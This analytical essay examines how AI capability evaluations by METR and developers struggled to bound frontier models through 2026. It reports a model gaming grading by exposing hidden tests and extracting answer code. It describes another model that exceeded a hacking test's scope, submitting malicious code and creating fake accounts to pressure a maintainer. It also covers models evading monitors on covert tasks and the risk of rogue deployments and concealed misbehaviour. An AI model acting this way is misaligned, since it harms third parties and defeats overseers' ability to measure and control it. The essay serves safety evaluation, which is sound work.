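Later training seldom removes an ability, so if an early checkpoint passes a test by breaking into a practice network, that is strong evidence that the released model can do it too.

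### From GPT-5 to Mythos 5

In August 2025, METR could still argue that a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5, lacked the abilities needed for threats such as automating AI research or spreading copies of itself without permission. In its report, METR argued that GPT-5 fell short by a reasonable margin.

That argument rested partly on assurances from OpenAI. A tester who can only send prompts to a model cannot find out, for example, whether training rewarded it for hiding its reasoning. If training did reward this, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability being tested.

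Three months later, METR reused the GPT-5 result to assess a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had already concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose these risks, so it mainly had to show that the new model was an incremental step. Its evidence, most of which could only come from OpenAI, was a test score in line with the earlier trend and the absence of risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives and what it could access.

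The score was a *50% time horizon* of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. METR gave a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If an agent became dangerous only once it could complete 40-hour projects, that threshold would be nearly seven times the top of the range.

By June 2026, METR could no longer show a margin like this with tests. It ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a small set meant to give a quick upper bound. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities. To set a bound from testing alone, METR would have needed more hard tasks that were ready to use.

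METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But METR also based this judgement on the general trend in AI progress and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. It said a more confident judgement would need more time, tests and information.

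### Why a high score sets no ceiling

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*H* / *t*)^*b*,

where *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model passes 90% of eight-hour tasks, which is odds of 9 to 1. If *b* is 2, the horizon is 24 hours. If *b* is 1, it is 72 hours. The tester needs failures on tasks of different lengths to estimate *b*, and a model that passes nearly everything supplies very few.

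This became a practical problem because most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). Running the same tasks more often would give a more precise estimate of the pass rate but wouldn't show where the model starts to fail.

Bova and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a theoretical model. If even the hardest task is below the danger threshold, the tests cannot detect an AI model crossing it.

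### How cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score

Later in June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its standard software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffolding. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

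METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring honest work but poorly suited to setting an upper limit, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. METR's 2024 guidelines count refusals as successes for much the same reason. Counting cheating as success gives a time horizon beyond 270 hours, where METR no longer considers its tasks reliable.

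Discarding the attempts does not help much, since it removes all the data from several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is reasonable evidence about what is likely, but weaker evidence for an upper limit, which must also cover the possibility that a model breaks sharply from the trend.

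### Judging models by trends, questionnaires and interviews

By September, METR was judging Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on trends and on information from Anthropic, which came from benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also used a source it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper bound. Readers therefore cannot check part of the evidence for that bound, which tests could no longer establish.

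In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 at Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought Anthropic might have trained the models specifically for similar tasks. But Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on Sunlight, which involves open-ended research and a written report, and on a test of conceptual arguments.

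METR suspected that real research depends more on foresight and judgement than most tests do, because its feedback is slower and more expensive. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR's questions had changed further by the time it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research. It also asked whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model, a question that no test of the model could answer.

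METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be another substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, again drawing on Anthropic's questionnaire and interview as well as the speedrun. METR thought full automation of AI research was still unlikely, but was uncertain about this.

### The November 2026 update

METR rebuilt its tests that autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which call for judgement.

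*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 3.2 between tests done six months apart, so a safety margin based on the slower growth of earlier years would be too small.

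The new numbers also depend more on estimates. METR timed people on its original tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the lengths of the added tasks are estimated. If people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, a model that can only just complete them has a time horizon about half as long as reported.

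Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on open-ended work.

These negative results give the inability argument a starting point again, but they need to be interpreted as carefully as the older ones. If METR's staff had read 20 independent designs and rejected them all, the 95% upper limit on the share of useful designs would still be 14%. Experts also have to judge the designs, so trying hundreds of prompts or fine-tuning a model until it does better would take a lot of their time.

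Premise 5, that the harm requires the missing ability, is a bigger problem. Poor judgement may well prevent a model from replacing a whole research team, but it would not stop the model from breaking into a computer. It also does not seem to prevent models from greatly speeding up research. In its October assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate and attributed most of the increase to AI, while models were still weak at judgement.

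### Agreement that the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of July. METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, were lesser reasons.

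The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

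This conclusion depends mostly on what the models are unable to do, yet four months earlier METR had been unable to put an upper bound on Mythos 5's capabilities with its own tests. Both findings can be right, since a catastrophe might require skills well beyond those in METR's software tasks. But the estimate of how far beyond comes from judgement and trends, and a developer who relies on a test to show when models have reached that level may get no warning.

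### Writing harder tests

The simplest response is to write harder tasks, which is still possible. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark covering fields such as cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement, on which the best model scored 12% in November 2026.

A low score helps show that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the tasks it failed are close to the level at which the ability becomes dangerous. A model might fail 88% of a very hard test and still be able to do everything a criminal needs. To set an upper limit, testers need tasks just below and just above the dangerous level, and they have to keep adding them as models approach it.

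Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of human time. If three people each attempt 30 week-long tasks, that takes 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. Month-long tasks would take about eight years. If the longest tasks are four times as long as current models can manage, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models will be able to complete them in just over seven months. Estimating task lengths instead of timing people avoids most of this work, but makes the scores less certain.

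Another option is a test with no maximum score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, an agent can always try to make training faster. METR has used it to measure an "expenditure horizon", the cost above which agents become more expensive than people at solving the same problem. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, people had achieved speed-ups of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved 1% to 1.5%.

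At $10,000 a run, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks would cost $3 million, about as much as METR allowed for its whole example protocol. Testers are also short of staff and time. Ten business days of access is not long when each task represents weeks of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some measurements may arrive well after a model's release, and that METR may skip some releases.

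### Watching models at work

Anthropic now relies more on its own staff's experience of using a model. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its automated AI research tests, so it stopped running those tests for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the most significant evidence was extensive daily use, in which the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions.

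Daily use covers long, messy work that is hard to turn into a test. But many of the weaknesses Anthropic describes are partly behavioural, and further training might remove them without teaching the model any new technical skill. Premise 3, that later training adds little, is therefore especially doubtful when an inability argument relies on these weaknesses.

Anthropic also built a test, CoBench, from its past work. The model gets the code, logs and internal messages from an earlier point in the company's history and has to find the causes of problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. But Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations, so even a test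 based on real work can underestimate a model.

Asking staff is quicker, but their answers may be unreliable. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two. METR suspected that the staff estimates were too high. Controlled studies would be better, but METR found them increasingly hard to run. Some developers held back work they expected AI to speed up, and many now use agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task hard to interpret.

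Evidence from real use also arrives late. On 22 September, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. About six weeks later, it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

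Anthropic had warned that its indicators lag and might miss very recent acceleration. This seriously limits their use as a warning system, because staff have to use a model widely before anyone can learn what it does.

### Relying on safeguards and good behaviour

A developer can also accept that a model may have the dangerous ability and argue that something else prevents the harm. Anthropic already does this for known biological weapons, relying on filters and access controls to keep the risk low. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable.

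On misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines the claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. If limited ability and safeguards could each prevent a catastrophe alone, and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time. But the failures are unlikely to be independent, because a model that is better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes is also more likely to evade monitoring and look harmless in alignment tests.

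Test results already cast doubt on the claim about covert ability. On LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded up to 15% of the time against the monitor Anthropic used when it assessed that model. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor and still reached 22% without extended reasoning, though only 13.9% with it. Anthropic judged that the claim was not significantly weaker, partly because of the better monitor, but a better monitor improves the safeguards and the claim is about what the model cannot do.

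Recent incidents make it harder to rely on models' good behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of a UK AISI hacking test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so the rate does not describe ordinary use. The incident does show that the model's behaviour was a poor substitute for those safeguards. Anthropic later raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber tests.

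METR had also studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says they plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. In 2023, ARC Evals could point to GPT-4's failure at the basic steps of replication, but a developer in 2026 has to show that its monitoring would catch such agents or that they could not do much harm.

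That evidence can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly obvious, because OpenAI had noticed and reported them. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell real improvement from better concealment, and the usual pre-release tests do not provide that access.
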